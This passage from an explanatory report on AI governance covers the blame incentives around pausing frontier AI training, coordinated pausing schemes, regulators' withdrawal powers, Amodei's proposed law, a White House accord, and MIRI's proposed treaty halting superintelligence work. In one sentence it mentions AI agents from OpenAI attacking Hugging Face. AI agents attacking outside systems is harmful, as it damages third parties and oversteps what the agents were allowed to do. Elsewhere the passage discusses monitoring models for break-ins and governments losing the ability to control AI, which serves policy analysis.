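| 3–4 | Caseworkers take over unfinished claims, starting with people who have no other income, and make provisional payments where necessary |
| 5–7 | Technical staff export the records, check that no other service needs the AI and disconnect it |

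The agency can now decide 8,000 claims a week, 5,000 by hand and 3,000 with the old software, so the queue grows by 2,000 a week. Telephone waits get longer just as worried claimants start calling. After four weeks, with 8,000 people waiting, 60 temporary caseworkers arrive under an agreement with neighbouring agencies. They raise capacity to 11,000 claims a week and clear the queue in another eight weeks. Without preparation, the 40 remaining caseworkers would have decided 2,000 claims a week, and 32,000 people would have been waiting after four weeks.

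Because switching the AI off is now fairly easy, a minister might do it after one bad headline. The agency can guard against this by requiring a published comparison of the AI's errors with the caseworkers' before anyone makes a suspension permanent. The agency has to measure the caseworkers' error rate before launch, because afterwards they will mostly see difficult claims, and their results will no longer be comparable.

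## Does it help if rivals stop together or the law requires it?

A chief executive risks much less by stopping when her rivals stop too, or when the law requires it. Her company loses fewer customers, and critics cannot single her out for something every leader did. But in early December 2026, the leaders of AI companies had made only loose promises to slow down together. Several authorities could order a model off the market, though few had clear power to halt one still in training.

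### Why stopping first costs the most

The earlier comparison of blame assumed that stopping a project removes the danger. In a race, rivals may create the same danger anyway. Suppose five developers are training similar models, each with a 2% chance of causing damage of 2,000, so each developer adds expected damage of 40. A developer that stops alone loses 20 because its model is late and 80 because customers move to rivals, for a total of 100. If all five stop, each loses only 20.

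Blame also changes when rivals stop. A chief executive might bear 0.9 of the blame for the cost of stopping if she stops alone, and 0.3 of the blame for an accident if she and her four rivals all continue. If the rivals have stopped, her share of the blame for stopping might fall to 0.5, and her share for an accident might rise to 0.9 because she would have been the only one still training.

| Situation | Blame for stopping | Expected blame for continuing | Safer choice for her |
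|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals continue | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Continue |
| Rivals stop | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | Stop |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out what she could gain by continuing while four rivals stop. That gain could be large, so a joint stop needs a way to check that everyone has stopped. Stopping together can also spread an unnecessary halt, as when European health ministers followed each other in suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine.

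### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI set out an early plan for a joint stop in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
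5. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes this different from one company's promise to pause. A developer that reports a bad result loses less ground, because its rivals have to pause too. That should weaken the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, where admitting that a model was dangerous could have meant falling behind. Amodei used similar reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, writing in September 2026 that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

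Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. The first version protects a chief executive least from blame, because she still has to choose whether to pause, and the fourth protects her most.

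A joint pause also increases the total loss from a false alarm. If each of the five developers loses 20 by pausing, together they lose 100 per alarm. If nine alarms in ten are false, they lose 1,000 for each real danger they catch. Pausing is worthwhile if that danger would have caused 2,000 in damage, but not if it would have caused 500.

The second and third versions may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they make or develop. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would say their case is different because they were holding back something dangerous, rather than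 something that protected the public. A court might accept that argument, but a chief executive would have to sign the agreement without knowing whether it would.

Governments can reduce the risk of competition lawsuits when rivals coordinate. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate with some protection from such lawsuits. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination that would help slow AI are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

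### Promises to slow down if others do

Company leaders have often said they would slow down if their rivals did. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. When asked at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Anthropic's safety policy still contains two such promises, both of which depend on what competitors have built.

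In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry. Parekh writes that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

Agreeing with an essay commits a chief executive to very little. None of these leaders would have to act until the others did, and if five companies each wait for the other four, all five will keep going. A conditional promise is more useful if it sets a date, defines how slowing down will be measured and names someone to check. Without these details, the promise may help leaders avoid blame for continuing, since each can claim to favour restraint and point to rivals who have not agreed to it.

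OpenAI's essay of 30 November has the same weakness. It proposes limits on AI's capabilities that developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work, but Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman suggest no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement.

These promises might still matter in a crisis. If one company stopped after a serious accident and asked the others to follow, chief executives who had said they would slow down with their rivals would have to explain any refusal. Until then, the promises offer little protection to whoever stops first.

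### Who can order a model off the market

The European Union has the most direct power to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks). Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

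The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. None of the 2026 company pauses described earlier came from a Commission request, so nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use the power or how a developer would respond.

Other authorities can reach a model through laws written for different purposes:

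| Authority | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National data-protection regulators in the EU | Limit or ban the processing of personal data | Italy's regulator kept ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023 |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict access on national security grounds | Its order to Anthropic in June 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Seek the deletion of models built from improperly used data | A 2021 settlement made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models |
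| Chinese regulators | Order a company to suspend a public generative AI service that breaks the rules | The power dates from rules issued in 2023 |

These powers mostly affect models that people already use. The AI Act covers models on the European market, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but its developer could still train the next one elsewhere. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state halt training.

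A developer can also use the European procedure to bind itself. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open talks with the company, and if the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A chief executive who wanted to restrict a model could make such an offer and, once the Commission had made it binding, truthfully tell her investors that she was no longer free to reverse it.

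### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants the United States to have power over training as well as release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory testing and warned that more aggressive regulation might be needed later. In his November essay, he outlined a law, based on five principles, that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on Parekh's account of the details.

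| Principle | What the law would do | Could it compel a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | No |
| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Yes, by blocking a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Place outsiders inside developers to check their safety practices | Not by itself |
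| Speed limit | Require a wait before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | Yes, for one kind of use and a limited time |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models whose capabilities have grown faster than their safety and security | Yes, in training or before release |

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei asks for a defined procedure so that officials do not decide arbitrarily or in secret. Anthropic had reason to care about this after the Commerce Department's order in June.

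In September, Amodei had suggested controlling the pace of frontier AI development by either limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making a model safer. With a threshold, a chief executive could tell investors that spending more on safety would get the model released, which she could not say about a fixed limit on computing power. But a threshold also gives her company a reason to dispute the test results.

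He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. The passage Mowshowitz quotes treats regulation and liability as complements. If compliance protected a company from lawsuits, an executive who had doubts about a model could release it as soon as it passed the official tests, and later deflect blame by pointing to the regulator's approval. Liability would still give her a reason to act on her doubts.

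Congress has not passed any of this. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a broad AI bill. However, the bill would normally need President Trump's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, so a state could adopt some of his principles first.

### The White House accord

The White House has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Huang. The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces in detail.

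Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team, and then an independent auditor or evaluator, is to check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

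None of the four layers requires a company to stop anything. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president also spoke in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The headline summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

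The accord could still change who gets blamed. Once an auditor has told a board committee that a safeguard is failing, the directors can no longer say that nobody warned them, so they bear more of the blame for continuing if the report eventually becomes public. The accord does much less to protect a chief executive from blame for stopping, because a rival can sign the same document, fix its problems while training continues, and take her customers.

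### Should the industry set the pace?

Less than two weeks before the signing, Dave Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies should not police themselves at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects outside evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

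He also argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns as much will probably depend on money from people invested in the company. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Amodei answers some of this in his November essay, where he now asks for an agency that could block his own company's training runs. He does not answer Karpf's complaint that the industry is shaping its own rules. Audits and waiting periods burden a large developer less than a smaller one, and Anthropic already does some of what Amodei wants to make compulsory. This gives legislators a reason to seek other advice, but it is weak evidence that the rules are bad. A company that already accepts a restriction has an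 interest in making its rivals accept it too, but a company acting out of caution would also want them to accept it.

Self-policing also protects an executive who wants to stop from blame less well than a law does. If the industry decides how fast to go, her shareholders know that she helped to make that decision, whereas she could not have changed a legislature's decision on her own.

### The Manchester Compact

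British prime minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on common principles. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

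Burnham acted partly on a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found "significant limitations" in the techniques developers now use to keep AI safe, and added that nobody has reliably shown those techniques would hold up as systems become more powerful, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It will publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

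As proposed, the compact could not compel a stop. Under the first guardrail, people should be able to step in, but Burnham has not said who would give the order or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The G20 has no power to enforce its agreements, so each government would have to pass its own law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China, but the US government has just chosen self-policing.

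An agreement without enforcement could still give a national leader some protection from blame. A minister who restricted a model could say she was applying a standard that other G20 governments had accepted.

### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require a halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the halt. The paper was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods.

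They would limit training by the number of calculations it uses, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It is also a tenth of the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

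To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and ban groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored buildings. In 2025, 16 Nvidia H100s cost about $500,000. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could not break the upper limit quickly, though many such clusters working together might. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

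Scher and colleagues want every country included in a halt because developers in countries left out could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The first country to stop is in the same position as the first company to stop, and its leader has to answer to voters for the lost lead.

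They acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their case depends on accepting that the danger is extreme. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider that risk unacceptable.

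### How governments could lose the option

Governments that do not want a halt today may want one later, when it may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Three directly concern politics and blame: society comes to depend on AI, AI companies gain influence, and states refuse to let other countries verify what they are doing.

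Dependence made automated benefits systems and GPT-4o harder to stop, and it does the same for AI across a whole economy. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, but company influence and the refusal of verification as reversible, presumably because a new government could change its policy more easily than a country could learn to work without AI.

The three also reinforce each other. In Barnett's scheme, dependence and company influence each make the other more harmful. For example, an AI company whose products run hospitals and tax offices could warn a minister that a halt would close them, and could use its influence to win more such contracts. Company influence also worsens the effects of a refusal to allow inspections. Without inspections, no country can be sure that its rivals have stopped, so restrictions on research may fail and dangerous models may be developed.

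The most lasting losses in his analysis are technical. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in about two years, and at the higher rate in about seven months. A limit that was strict when governments agreed on it would then allow dangerous models unless governments kept lowering it.

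A dangerous model that already exists is also much harder to control than one that nobody has trained. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that the finished model can run on a few. Its weights can fit on an ordinary storage drive, so a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. A minister who waits for clear evidence will find it easier to justify a stop, but the dangerous model may already exist by then, and a stop may achieve less.

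Barnett recommends that governments prepare now, while most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. A minister should find it much easier to defend tracking chips as part of this preparation than to defend a halt, because tracking does not take away anyone's product. It could still have side effects, since Barnett warns that states that expect a future ban may stockpile chips before it arrives.

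### The case against a general pause

Opponents of a general pause say it would fail, do harm, or both. Amodei and Trump fear losing ground to China or other authoritarian states. If a halt cannot bind every serious competitor, they argue, it will remove only the most careful developers from the race.

Delay also harms people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would cause many deaths. Those victims would be as hard to identify as the people saved when an accident is prevented, so a politician who ordered a halt might never be blamed for their deaths.

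A pause could make later progress more dangerous. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers need capable models to study, and that a halt would push development into secrecy or into countries with weaker rules. She also warned of sudden progress when the pause ended. If the computing power developers can afford for their largest training run grows fourfold each year, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it, with no models in between for researchers to learn from.

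Others object to giving governments this power. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, replied that the pause would need government intervention. He said that having governments pause technologies they do not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent.

Scher and colleagues would answer some of these objections with verification and limits on research, which are meant to prevent both secret projects and a sudden jump after the halt. But those measures make the halt more intrusive, which gives governments more reason to refuse it. The two sides disagree about whether developers can reduce the danger of AI as well as how great it is. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. He thinks careful developers can lower that risk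 while they keep building, but the MIRI researchers think nobody knows how to.

They also disagree about what anyone would do with the time. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He still wants developers to gain that time by slowing down together while continuing to train models.
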